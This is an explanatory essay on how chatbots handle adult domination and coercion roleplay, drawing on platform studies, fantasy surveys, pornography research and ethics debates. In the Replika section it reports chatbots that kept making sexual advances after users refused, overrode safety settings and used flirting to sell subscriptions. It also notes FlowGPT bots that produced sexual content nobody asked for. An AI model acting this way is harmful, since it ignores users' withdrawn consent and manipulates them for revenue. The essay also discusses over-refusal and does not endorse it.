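# How AI Should Handle Requests for Domination, Degradation or Coercion Roleplay

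## What users ask for, and why it is hard to judge

Roleplay with a chatbot is interactive fiction in which the user and the model each speak for a character. People wrote stories together this way on forums and Discord servers long before language models could take part, and many of the same plots now appear in chatbot roleplay. In some of them, one character controls, humiliates or threatens another: a kidnapper and a captive, a strict master and a servant, a critic who finds nothing to praise. These can all be called power-imbalance roleplay. Adults ask for it, sometimes as erotica and sometimes as adventure or horror, and the companies that run chatbots have to decide what the model should do. Sexual content involving minors is off limits in any story, so the open questions concern adult users and adult characters.

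Suppose one adult user writes, "You're the warlord who has just captured my spy. Interrogate her, and don't be nice about it." Another spends several messages describing how much she hates herself, then writes, "Be someone who despises me and tell me why." Both want the model to speak cruelly in a character's voice, and a list of forbidden words would treat them alike. If anything, the interrogation will contain nastier language. But its target is a fictional spy, in a plot the user chose. The second request has hardly any plot, and the insults would be aimed at the user herself, about things she has just said she believes. The sensible response to the second user is probably to decline the roleplay and talk to her.

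### The character, the user and the world outside the chat

A request for this kind of roleplay can involve what happens to a character, what the real user agrees to, and what a character tells the user to do outside the chat. Much of the difficulty in judging requests comes from treating these as the same thing.

In depicted non-consent, a character does not consent to what happens, but the user has chosen the story. An example is a captive who begs for release. Such scenes are common in published fiction. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of Character.AI, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) speculate that the platform's kidnap plots come from popular romantic fantasy, where a woman falls in love with her captor.

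User consent is the real user's informed and revocable agreement to what the model is doing. The user's character can refuse everything while the user still consents, or keep saying yes after the user has stopped consenting. A user who writes out of character that they have had enough has withdrawn consent, whatever their character said a line earlier.

A domineering character may also give orders for the user to carry out in real life, such as skipping dinner, staying up until three, sending money or texting an ex. Obeying them has real effects even though they are part of the story. Consent still matters here, but it is less decisive, because people can agree to things that hurt them and the model can't see the result.

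These are often harder to tell apart in a chat than on paper. When a user playing a captive writes "stop", it may be the character's line or the user's own wish. When a user gives his character his own name, job and body, little fiction separates him from the insults. Many Character.AI scenes also address the player directly. Kieserman and colleagues quote one popular character that opens with "You had been captured by the task force". Someone in a good mood who wants a sneering critic to tear into his chess game might phrase the request exactly as the woman who hates herself did. Their earlier messages may show the difference, but sometimes nothing in the chat does.

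### Where the user stands in the story

Which role the user plays also matters. When the user plays the dominated party, the model speaks as the captor or the boss, and a real person reads every threat and order. *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot on FlowGPT, a site where people share customised chatbots, that introduces itself as the user's owner. User consent matters most in such a scene, because the user is the one who can be hurt.

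When the user plays the dominant role, the model plays the victim's character. One FlowGPT user played a slave master pursuing an enslaved character, and the chatbot described her horror and her attempt to escape. No real person receives the abuse, so the concern shifts to what the user is rehearsing. Whether rehearsal in fiction affects anything outside it is an empirical question with its own literature.

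A user can also direct a story without playing a part in it, by asking for a scene between two invented people. Of the 376 FlowGPT chatbots that Li and colleagues examined, 63 were story generators of this kind, with no identity of their own. These requests are the closest to ordinary requests for fiction, and there seems to be little reason for a model to treat them much differently from a novelist's request for a cruel chapter. But someone who starts as the narrator of a prison drama may be speaking as the prisoner twenty messages later, and the model has to detect the change.

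### How a chatbot product is layered

Several parties shape what the model writes. The provider trains it and may publish a model specification, a written description of how the model should behave. An operator, meaning a business or developer that builds a product on the model, adds instructions, such as to stay in character in an adult fiction app or to decline romance in a homework helper. The user then adds her own messages. Separate models called classifiers label messages, for example as sexual or as showing distress, and can trigger a block or a warning. Each layer has only some of the relevant information. The operator may know that the user is an adult, but signs that she is in distress may appear only in the conversation. A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss what she wrote earlier.

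On Character.AI, users also write the characters. A creator fills in a name and a greeting, and optionally a tagline, a description and a longer definition, all of which go to the model. To test how reliably the model uses this text, Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one character, put its age in a single field of each (ten copies for each of four fields), and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine answered correctly and one refused. They then made 50 copies with conflicting ages in different fields and found no consistent order of priority among the fields. Copies with more contradictions were more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere in their text. The same problem presumably affects other instructions, so a conflicting line elsewhere may override one saying that a scene is consensual or that a character must never do something.

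When a scene goes wrong, it is often unclear who is responsible. In the Reddit posts that the same researchers read, some people blamed the platform, some blamed inexperienced creators, and some asked the complaining user what he had done to provoke the chatbot. A few creators warned in their greetings that they did not fully control what the character might say.

### How common these requests are

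Published usage figures mostly cover broader categories, such as roleplay or romance, and they vary enormously by product. On general-purpose assistants the shares are tiny. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025 and found that self-expression was a relatively small part of use. United Nations University's summary of that study, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, puts games and role-play at 0.4% of messages, or about ten million a day. The share depends heavily on how the category is defined. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 11% for "Expressing", which includes personal reflection and exploration as well as play.

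The share is even lower for Claude. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. Anthropic attributes this to training that actively discourages such interactions. The analysts also lowered the number by excluding story-writing requests and any roleplay with fewer than four messages from the user. Their categories were narrow too. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) says that sexual roleplay requires detailed descriptions of sexual acts, fetishes or fantasies, and that romantic roleplay centres on affection or love, so the warlord and the spy would fall into neither. The figure therefore shows how much romance and erotica remained despite Claude's training against it, and gives almost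 no information about demand for domination.

Roleplay is much more common where the rules are looser. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and found that roleplay accounted for about 52% of the text handled by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That share is measured in tokens (fragments of words), so a few people with very long scenes count for a lot, and the category ranges from casual chat to complex games. Still, the study gives light content filtering as one reason for the pattern, and some of the demand missing from ChatGPT and Claude has probably gone elsewhere.

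Public discussion is a poor guide to what users ask for. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities about AI companions, found that sexual or erotic roleplay was the main topic of under 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. The study assigned each post only one topic, so a post about companionship that also mentioned erotic roleplay counted as companionship. People may also prefer not to discuss their sex lives with strangers.

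The best evidence on domination specifically comes from Character.AI. Between April and August 2025, Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 character descriptions. They analysed the 1,468 most popular in English and a random sample of 1,000, along with 2,078 Reddit posts by the platform's users. The popular characters had a median of about 28.8 million message exchanges, compared with 796 for the random ones. The popular sample is therefore a rough guide to what people play, and the random sample to what creators write.

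| What the description establishes | Popular sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsessive jealousy | 18% | 9% |
| High-stakes situation, such as capture or injury | 10% | 10% |

Creators usually put the user in the weaker position. The chatbot plays a chief executive and the user an assistant, or the chatbot plays a celebrity and the user a fan. In one popular scene, the mafia is holding the user over a debt. When there is violence, the character is more often violent towards the user than the reverse. Most of the characters with a stated gender are men, and many of them give the user orders, so the popular image of a man ordering a compliant chatbot about doesn't fit this platform well.

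The categories are broad, however. A character who is a rich chief executive counts as a power imbalance, and a devoted boyfriend who "would kill for you" counts as violent, so 26% and 22% overstate the share of captors and tormentors. The coders' overall agreement was high (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they found power imbalance one of the harder labels to settle. Character.AI also admitted users from the age of thirteen at the time, so the popularity figures mix adult and teenage tastes. Above all, the researchers read character descriptions rather than conversations, so they can report what creators wanted a character to do but not what it did or what users typed back.

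The Reddit posts help a little with that. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much, and filters that cut a reply off halfway annoyed people. But some users had received coercive sexual material that distressed them. One of them posted a screenshot with a trigger warning for descriptions of sexual assault.

Li and colleagues examined actual conversations, though from an unusual part of the market. In May 2024 they gathered FlowGPT chatbots tagged NSFW ("not safe for work"), kept the 376 that met their criteria, and analysed 307 sessions that users had made public. Using two automated detectors, they found violence in 14% to 21% of users' contributions, depending on the detector, and insults in about 12%. On the chatbots' side, one detector flagged violence in 18.9% of sessions and the other in only 4.9%. The higher figure comes from a language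 model whose agreement with human coders on this label was very weak (0.24 in the final test), so the figures for users are more reliable. Some of the material involved minors and would be forbidden under any rule.

In 16.6% to 22.8% of the sessions, the chatbot produced sexual content although the user had written none. Opening a chatbot tagged NSFW suggests the user expects some such content, but it doesn't amount to agreeing to a particular scene. The researchers pooled each user's messages, so they could not see whether a user had agreed during the scene with a reply such as "yes, go on".

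The closest available evidence on private conversations on a mainstream companion platform is a set of donated chats. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, obtained 4,664 sessions from 237 adult Character.AI users in the United States. Romantic or intimate roleplay appeared in 68.0% of sessions, and what the researchers call risky and dark roleplay, involving illicit or taboo scenarios, appeared in 30.7%. The donors were regular users who chose which chats to share, so neither percentage is representative of users in general. The "dark" category also includes more than domination.

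The same donors also looked for emotional and social support in 80.3% of sessions. Dark roleplay appeared in 30.7%, so at least 11% of sessions must have contained both. In the conversations where people disclosed the most about themselves, emotional distress came up in 60.8% and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. A user who wants the AI to play a captor sometimes also needs help in the same session, so a system that classifies each conversation as either roleplay or support-seeking will get some wrong.

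## What is known about effects on users

Providers writing rules for this kind of roleplay would like to know how often it leaves users pleased, bored or upset, but most of the relevant research studied related activities. Surveys of sexual fantasy and studies of pornography cover many thousands of people, but those people imagined or watched scenes without a partner responding to them. Research on AI companions covers the right technology but usually groups affectionate chat with captivity plots. Self-selection is a problem in all of this research. People who seek out dark material already differ from other people, so later differences between the two groups may have little to do with the material.

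### How common the fantasies are

Fantasies about domination are common. Joyal, Cossette and Lapierre (2015), in *What Exactly Is an Unusual Sexual Fantasy?*, asked 799 women and 717 men in Quebec to rate their interest in 55 fantasies from 0 to 7. The table gives the share who rated each fantasy 3 or higher.

| Fantasy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Being dominated sexually | 64.6% | 53.3% |
| Dominating someone sexually | 46.7% | 59.6% |
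| Being tied up for sexual pleasure | 52.1% | 46.2% |
| Being spanked or whipped | 36.3% | 28.5% |
| Being forced to have sex | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| Forcing someone to have sex | 10.8% | 22.0% |

The table includes people who rated their interest at 3, which meant "weak" on this scale. The average rating for being forced to have sex was 1.6 among women and 1.8 among men, both below "very weak". The true rates may be lower than the table shows, because the sample leaned young, with an average age of about 30, and people who volunteer for sex research tend to be more open about sex than people who decline.

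People who fantasise about being dominated often also fantasise about dominating someone. The correlation between the two was 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. The role a user picks is therefore weak evidence about the user, who may well play the opposite role at other times.

Estimates of how many women have rape fantasies depend heavily on how researchers ask. *The nature of women's rape fantasies* (2009) used a checklist that followed the legal definition of rape, and 62% of 355 female undergraduates reported having had such a fantasy. That is more than twice the share of women in Quebec who reported fantasies of being forced. A detailed checklist presumably identifies more fantasies than a single blunt question does, and the student survey counted anyone who had ever had one. Among students who had the fantasy, the median frequency was about four times a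 year, though 14% of participants reported it at least weekly. Of the fantasies, 45% were wholly erotic, 9% were wholly aversive and 46% were a mixture.

A user may choose a frightening scene and be frightened by it without anything having gone wrong. Signs of fear in the user's messages are therefore a reason for the chatbot to ask whether the user wants to continue the scene, but they aren't enough on their own to justify ending it.

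### Why a fantasy is not a wish

Someone who fantasizes about being raped decides who the attacker is, what he does and when it stops. The victim of a real assault controls none of these things. People can therefore enjoy imagining a loss of control while keeping complete control. A sincere wish to be raped would also be close to a contradiction, since rape is by definition against the victim's will.

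About half of the women in Quebec who wrote out a submissive fantasy added that they would not want it to happen in real life. That is roughly fifteen people, since only 158 women described a favourite fantasy and about 19% of them focused on their own submission. The questionnaire had not asked whether they wanted the fantasy to come true, so the silence of the others doesn't show that they did.

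These fantasies also don't seem to come from low self-regard, at least on average. Bivona, Critelli and Clark (2012), in *Women's Rape Fantasies*, tested three explanations on 355 female undergraduates: openness to sexual experience, the wish to feel desirable, and blame avoidance, the idea that imagining force lets a woman enjoy sex without feeling responsible for it. Openness received the strongest support, desirability some, and blame avoidance none. Women with higher self-esteem had rape fantasies more often and found them more arousing. An average like this is no guide to a user who has just written that she hates herself and wants to hear why she deserves it, but it does count against treating every request for a cruel scene as a symptom of low self-regard.

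There is less evidence about people who imagine doing the forcing. The Quebec survey did not ask whether any of them had acted on the fantasy. Joyal and colleagues also review a 2004 study of 162 adults by Zurbriggen and Yost, in which men's fantasies of dominance were associated with greater acceptance of rape myths (false beliefs that excuse rapists or blame victims). A correlation with attitudes doesn't establish one with acts, and it can't show whether the fantasies shaped the beliefs or the other way round. Still, most of the reassuring findings concern women who imagine submission, so they shouldn't be generalized to everyone.

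Surveys of fantasy also don't show how people fare when they practise consensual kink, since many respondents will never have tried it. Joyal and colleagues suggest that people with sadomasochistic fantasies may be at least as sexually satisfied as others, but they did not measure satisfaction. They have better grounds for their clinical view that a sexual fantasy amounts to a disorder when it is compulsive or causes distress, impairment or sexual dysfunction. They therefore recommend considering a fantasy's effect as well as its theme.

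Research on the mental health of kink practitioners is more relevant here than research on how common the fantasies are, but even very good results would apply only partly to chatbot users. Kink partners can negotiate beforehand and see each other flinch, whereas a chatbot has only the user's text, and the user may not have negotiated anything.

### What pornography research can and cannot settle

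When the user plays the dominant role, the worry is that practising cruelty in fiction makes people crueller in real life. Researchers have studied for about fifty years whether pornography has a similar effect, and they still disagree.

Much of the dispute is between meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one estimate. *A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who consumed more pornography reported more sexual aggression. The link held for men and women, and in both one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time. It was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression, and violent content seemed to strengthen it.

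In *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media*, Burnay, Kepes and Bushman (2021) analysed a much broader set of studies, 166 in total, with 124,236 participants. They give the average correlation in Wright and colleagues' analysis as 0.28. They themselves found a correlation with aggressive behaviour of 0.19 for sexualised media and 0.33 for media that were both sexualised and violent. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so 0.28 corresponds to about 8% and 0.33 to about 11%.

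Ferguson and Hartley read the evidence very differently in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020), finding no good evidence of a link between nonviolent pornography and sexual aggression, and only a weak correlation for violent pornography. UTSA (2020), Hartley's university, announced that they had examined more than 50 studies and that the findings suggest no connection at all between pornography and sexual violence. That claim is stronger than the paper's, which includes the weak correlation for violent pornography.

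Some of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Burnay and colleagues included everything from scantily clad video game characters to hard-core films, and their measures of aggression ranged from electric shocks in a laboratory to self-reported sexual assault. Wright and colleagues looked only at actual sexual aggression. The teams also disagree about how much to trust the underlying studies. Ferguson and Hartley found that better-designed studies tended to show weaker links, while studies with one-sided citations, which may indicate that the researchers expected a particular result, tended to show stronger links. Burnay and colleagues checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, and concluded that it had not unduly influenced their findings.

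*The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men* (Dowling and Doherty, 2025) reports that Ferguson and Hartley's estimate for violent pornography in one-off surveys was statistically significant. After Ferguson and Hartley corrected it for publication bias, it fell just below the minimum size they had set for practical importance. A slightly lower minimum would have led to a different conclusion from the same data.

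The correlation also varies widely between settings. Across all the outcomes they pooled, Burnay and colleagues expected the true correlation in a new setting to fall between −0.11 and 0.41. They found only a small and statistically uncertain difference between sexual violent media and violent media without sexual content (r = 0.07), which suggests that violence matters more than sex. If so, a provider worried about users rehearsing cruelty has no obvious reason to allow a non-sexual torture scene but forbid an erotic one.

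This evidence doesn't establish causation. Violent pornography might make men more aggressive, or aggressive men might prefer violent pornography, and Ferguson and Hartley concluded that the existing evidence can't show which. Experiments remove self-selection by randomly assigning people to watch the material. But no ethical experiment can let participants commit a sexual assault, so researchers measure things like the shocks participants give or their stated intentions, usually just after a short exposure. Whole-population comparisons use records of actual sexual violence but can't isolate the effect of pornography. In several countries, recorded sexual violence held steady or fell as pornography became easier to get, but policing, sex education and gender equality were changing too.

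To try to establish the order of events, Dowling and Doherty asked almost 2,000 heterosexual men in Australia, aged 20 to 45, about pornography they had viewed more than a year earlier and sexual violence they had committed in the past year. Viewing pornography in general was not significantly linked to recent sexual violence. Men who had ever deliberately watched violent pornography were more than twice as likely to report it, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for other differences between the men. There was still a small increase in risk among men who watched violent pornography more often.

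Two attitudes, hostility towards women and a detached, promiscuous approach to sex, accounted for a little under half of that increase. Among men who had already committed sexual violence before the past year, they accounted for none of it. Dowling and Doherty make no causal claim, and these findings depend on men remembering and admitting what they did.

These results may also not transfer well to chatbots. Researchers often don't define "violent" pornography clearly, so they can group a film of consensual bondage with a recording of a real assault. They nearly always measure aggression towards other people, which is much more relevant to users who play the captor than to users who play the captive. Kieserman and colleagues found that scenes on Character.AI usually put the user in the weaker position.

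Interaction could strengthen or weaken the effect. Burnay and colleagues predicted stronger effects for active media such as games than for films, because players are more engaged, and a user who writes the captor's lines is more active still. But a model, unlike a film, can adapt the story to each user, and it can give the victim's character a voice and show what the cruelty does to her. We can only guess whether that changes anything for the user.

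### What the companion studies add

Zhang and colleagues, whose study of donated Character.AI chats showed how often dark roleplay turns up, also surveyed 1,131 adult users about their well-being. Six questions covered life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But the 11.8% who gave companionship as their main reason reported lower well-being than other users at the same intensity (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). Among users who donated chats, those with a larger share of sessions involving companionship also reported lower well-being (−0.27).

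The gap was wider among companionship users who used chatbots most intensively and among those most willing to tell a chatbot personal things. These two findings are less certain than the main result because they appeared only when the researchers classified users by their single stated main purpose, which put about 130 people in the companionship group. Neither appeared when the researchers classified users by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

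A one-off survey can't show whether people felt bad before or after they began using chatbots for company. People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for this purpose, and people who already felt bad may have sought it out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest following users over time or randomly assigning them to different kinds of use. Their measures of companionship also group friends, confidants and lovers together, so the results can't isolate power-imbalance roleplay or show whether someone whose chatbot plays a kidnapper fares better or worse than someone whose chatbot plays a devoted husband.

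Two studies from 2026 look more closely at compulsive use. *Frictionless Love* compares AI companions in different roles, such as soulmate or guide. It reports benefits such as intimacy and emotional connection, but also signs of behavioural addiction, including deep attachment, use of the chatbot to change one's mood, and damage to offline relationships. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* draws on accounts by people who felt hooked. Those who described compulsive sexual use were drawn by the range of content and the ability to get exactly the scene they wanted. The paper treats sexual use as one of the uses of chatbots that can become compulsive, not as a separate type of addiction. Such accounts are good evidence that some people struggle to stop, but they can't show how many do, or whether the same people would otherwise have been compulsive about something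 else.

### Unwanted sex on Replika, and what happened when it stopped

Replika is a companion app with more than ten million registered users. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of it posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews, used software to find the 35,105 negative ones, and had a language model pick out complaints of sexual harassment. They then checked the model's selections by hand, which left 800 reviews.

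In about 22% of these reviews, the chatbot kept making advances after the user had objected, sometimes after several plain refusals. In another 85 reviews, a safety feature had failed, and the chatbot flirted with users who had voted messages down, told it to stop or set the relationship to "brother". Even some people who had chosen the romantic setting complained, including one who had paid for it and wrote that the character assaulted them in roleplay. A further 93 reviewers saw the flirting as a sales tactic, because the chatbot would start something sexual and then ask for a subscription.

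The 800 complaints are about 2% of the negative reviews, but this does not measure the share of users who had such an experience, because most users presumably never write a review and nobody checked the reviews that the language model passed over. The complaints also provide little evidence about people who wanted a dark scene and got one. Only 23 of the 800 concerned roleplay that had become uncomfortable.

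Self-selection is a weaker objection here than elsewhere. Someone who reports that the chatbot carried on after "no" is describing what the software did, and their personality doesn't explain that behavior. Reviewers wrote of discomfort, disgust and in some cases psychological distress, but a review can't show how long the distress lasted.

The company's changes to the app came closer to an experiment. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when Replika introduced erotic selfies from male avatars. (The paper gives December 2023 in one place, which must be an error because its data end in October 2023.) The company restricted erotic roleplay and other sexual features in early 2023, after Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italian users' personal data, and complaints fell considerably.

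The company made this change for everyone, so users' own choices can't easily explain the fall. Other things might, including press coverage at the time and the departure of users who had been complaining. The simplest explanation is still that the chatbot harassed fewer people because it made fewer advances.

A count of harassment complaints leaves out users who wanted the erotic roleplay and lost it. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to a chatbot's behaviour distressed users who had become attached to it. Providers should take such distress seriously before withdrawing a feature overnight. But it doesn't show that the roleplay was good for those users, because people also miss things that were bad for them. To find out whether it was, researchers would need well-being scores for the same people before and after the change, and a comparison group who had never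 used erotic roleplay. Even then, they would be measuring the effects of both the absence of roleplay and a sudden change in a familiar companion.

### Possible benefits

Private exploration is the benefit with the most direct testimony. Users quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* said chatbots let them explore sexual content that they feared would be unacceptable offline. Many people have fantasies they would not want to live out, and a text scene lets them explore these without a partner they could hurt or be embarrassed in front of. This explains the appeal, but appeal is weak evidence of benefit. The same paper lists easy access to exactly the scene a user wants as a reason people become addicted.

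A user could also rehearse saying no. Someone who finds it hard to refuse a bullying manager might play the scene several times and try different answers, or might learn what it is like to say "stop" and have everything stop. This is plausible, but only if the model honours the refusal. Many of the Replika reviewers said no and found that it made no difference. Neither the reviews nor the Character.AI survey measured whether anyone became more assertive.

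The argument that roleplay can give users control over a feared theme rests mostly on research into fantasies. In the student survey, 46% of rape fantasies were both erotic and aversive, so many people already fantasize about something that partly frightens them. A scene that the user can slow down, rewrite or end might serve the same purpose. One important difference is that the model, unlike a private fantasy, can produce lines the user did not choose or expect.

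### Possible harms

That loss of control might also re-traumatise someone. A request for a forced-sex scene is not a sign of past abuse. A 1998 study of 137 college women by Strassberg and Lockerd, included in Joyal and colleagues' review, found no relation between having experienced sexual coercion and having fantasies of force. But assault is common enough that some of the people who ask will have lived through it. Dowling and Doherty cite an estimate that one in five Australian women has experienced sexual violence since the age of 15. The Replika reviews and the Reddit posts about Character.AI show that unexpected coercive content can upset people at the time, but not whether it brings back symptoms of trauma.

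There is more evidence for dependence than for any other effect, though nearly all of it is self-reported. In addition to the two studies of compulsive use, there is a survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, in which some users described excessive use, emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people. Others, and sometimes the same people, described less loneliness and better moods. There is no evidence in these accounts that domination is more habit-forming than romance, and users may well find an affectionate companion that is always available harder to leave than a contemptuous one.

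The pornography research is relevant to one harm in particular, that users learn to disregard refusal, and it supports modest concern about men who often seek out violent material. The content of the scene may matter too. Burnay and colleagues predicted larger effects when a victim appears to enjoy the violence, because they expected this to reinforce the myth that women like rough treatment. A roleplay in which the victim's character says no but always ends up delighted would reinforce the same myth, with the user as the one who ignores her refusal. This is a prediction from theory, but it gives some reason to care about how a model plays the victim as well as whether it agrees to play.

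Of the possible harms, reinforced self-contempt has the least evidence but could be the most serious. When a user has told a chatbot what she dislikes about herself, a character who despises her can use those details to insult her for as long as she keeps typing. The surveys of fantasy don't describe her situation, because they ask about sexual interest, and the women with more frequent rape fantasies had higher self-esteem on average. The Character.AI survey is somewhat more relevant. Among people who used chatbots mainly for company, it found that greater readiness to disclose was associated with lower well-being, but it did not record the chatbots' replies. If this harm exists, it probably affects a minority of users, and an average across everyone who enjoys a cruel critic could easily hide it.

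### A study that would measure the effect

Measuring the effect of power-imbalance roleplay itself would require a randomised trial. The participants would be adults who already want such scenes, because it would be wrong to assign one to someone who had not asked for it. They would agree to accept whichever kind of roleplay they were assigned, and could stop at any time.

A study could divide users into three equal groups. The first would play power-imbalance scenes for, say, eight weeks. The second would use the same model to play scenes that are just as long and intimate, but whose characters are equals. The third would do no roleplay during that time. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of domination. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of roleplay in general, which is the effect existing companion research is most likely to have detected.

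The researchers could also randomly assign the dominant or submissive role to participants willing to play either. The overlap between the two kinds of fantasy in Quebec suggests that many participants would be willing. The model would honour every stop signal in every group, because testing what happens when a chatbot ignores refusals would mean harming people to confirm what the Replika reviewers have already reported.

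The outcomes should match the effects that people hope for or fear:

- For self-contempt, a standard questionnaire on self-criticism, taken before, during and after.
- For dependence, logged hours of use, and whether participants can stay away for a week when the researchers ask them to.
- For refusal, a text exchange with a real person who declines to answer a personal question. Raters who don't know which group the participant was in would judge whether they keep pushing, and a similar exchange could test whether participants find it easier to say no themselves.
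- For trauma, interviews with a clinician about intrusive memories and sleep.

A further round six months later would show whether any effects lasted. The researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance and compare people by the group they were assigned to, including those who quit. Excluding them would reintroduce self-selection, because the people who hated the scenes would quit first. Participants would know what they were playing, so their expectations could still influence their answers, which makes the logged hours and the judged conversations especially valuable.

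The trial would have to be fairly large. If the true effect is a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly a correlation of 0.1, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly 1,200 people in all, before allowing for dropouts. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many. Testing whether the effect differs between people with high and low self-esteem would also take a much larger sample, and that comparison may matter more than the average effect.

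Even a good trial could miss rare harms. If none of 390 people in a group suffers a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of people observed. On a service where a million adults play such scenes, that would be close to 8,000 people. An ethical trial would also exclude people with current suicidal thoughts, who may be most at risk. A provider would therefore still need to watch for serious incidents among ordinary users after the trial.

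## Whether an AI should take part at all

Better evidence about the effects of this roleplay would not fully settle whether a model should play a captor or a victim. Some people think a company may write any fiction that adults want and that hurts nobody. Others think it is wrong to act out cruelty even when nobody gets hurt, or wrong to make money from it. Philosophers have mostly debated this in the context of video games and sex robots, and some of their arguments work less well for text.

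### The case for taking part

The main argument appeals to adult autonomy:

1. Adults may read and write fiction about things that would be terrible in real life.
2. Power-imbalance roleplay is fiction, and nothing in it can hurt the characters.
3. So if the user consents, the scene wrongs nobody, and a model may take part.

The first premise has a long literary history. In Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa* (1748), one of the most admired English novels of its century, a man imprisons and rapes the heroine. Anyone who accepts the novel but objects to the chatbot has to explain the difference. The argument only needs to show that a provider may take part, so it is consistent with the correct reply that the freedom to read a book doesn't oblige anyone to write it, and that a company can turn down a commission just as a novelist can.

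The second premise needs more care, because text alone can wrong people. *The Law and Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault* (Danaher, 2018) recounts a 1993 case in LambdaMOO, a virtual world made entirely of text. One user ran a program that took control of two other users' characters and forced the characters into sexual acts without those users' consent.

In a chat with a model, the only person who could be coerced for real is a user who plays the captive, if the model carries on after she withdraws consent. The claim that there is no victim is therefore true only when the model runs the scene properly. It may also be false when a character is a real, identifiable person.

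A second argument is that refusing harms users. Fantasies of being dominated are common, and a model that treats such a request as a warning sign may make an ordinary person feel ashamed. But a provider can avoid most of this harm by having the model decline politely, so the argument is stronger against lecturing users than against refusing them.

Users who are refused may also go to less careful products, which are easy to find. In the comments on *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a forum post about erotic chat, one reader notes that anyone can run a small version of DeepSeek at home, and reports that it complied with an explicit request in about 13 of 15 attempts. This was one person's test of one prompt, and it doesn't show how many refused users would switch.

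Refusing can cause more harm than it prevents if enough of the people refused go to a less careful service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful service leaves 1% of its users badly upset and a careless one 5%. By refusing 1,000 people, the careful service avoids upsetting ten of them. If more than 200 of them then go to the careless service, more than ten get upset there, and the refusal has done net harm. The threshold is higher if a famous product that allowed such scenes would also attract people who would never have looked for them. Only a service that really is more careful can make this argument. Replika could not have made it, because its chatbot kept making advances after users objected.

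### The gamer's dilemma

Many people who are comfortable killing characters in video games would be appalled by a game about child sexual abuse. *The gamer's dilemma* (Luck, 2009) examines the arguments for treating the two differently. The usual defence of virtual murder, that nobody gets hurt, also applies to virtual child sexual abuse. Players must therefore find a morally relevant difference between the two, accept both, or reject both.

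The player's character doesn't obviously distinguish virtual abuse from virtual murder. Danaher explains in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* that Luck grants that someone may enjoy virtual abuse because he is attracted to real abuse. But someone may likewise enjoy virtual murder because he is attracted to real murder, and other players may enjoy either one only because it breaks a taboo.

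A ban on sexual content involving minors doesn't have to wait for a solution to the gamer's dilemma. IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma*, an explainer from a technology-ethics institute, describes the philosopher Christopher Bartel's reply that virtual paedophilia differs from virtual murder because it is an instance of child pornography. That reason doesn't extend to adult characters, so the dilemma also arises for sexual violence against them. Aeon's *Brutality is common in video games, but not sexual violence. Why?* (2018) points out that neither virtual murder nor virtual sexual violence has a real victim. A provider therefore needs a reason for letting a user torture a captured spy in roleplay but not dominate her sexually.

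One option is to reject both. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* distinguishes simulating a wrong from other ways of representing it, and concludes that virtual murder is wrong too, whatever its effects on the player. That would make much ordinary gaming wrong, and most readers will probably trust their view of ordinary games more than the theory.

*Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* instead attributes the different reactions to conventions of taste. A provider that accepted this could still decline to roleplay sexual violence, as a family restaurant declines to show horror films, but it shouldn't tell users that asking was wrong.

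*A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* offers the most useful answer for roleplay. It argues that context matters more than the type of act, so some virtual murders are wrong as well. A scene that celebrates a real massacre seems worse than an erotic scene in which a warlord captures a character whose player wants that to happen. A rule based only on sexual content would wrongly treat the erotic scene as the worse of the two.

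### Danaher and Sparrow on simulated rape

Danaher asked whether the law should ban robots made for simulating rape, even if their use affected nobody else. He tentatively argued for a ban from two premises: the criminal law may sometimes regulate wrongful conduct that doesn't harm others, and simulated rape is conduct of that kind. The second premise also matters to a company's content policy.

To defend that premise, Danaher draws on the philosopher Stephanie Patridge, who argues that some images have a social meaning that no reasonable person can deny. In *Custer's Revenge*, a 1982 game, the player directs General Custer to rape a Native American woman. Someone who enjoys this either wants the real thing or is insensitive to what the image means in a society with a history of sexual violence and racism. Danaher thinks both reflect badly on a person's character.

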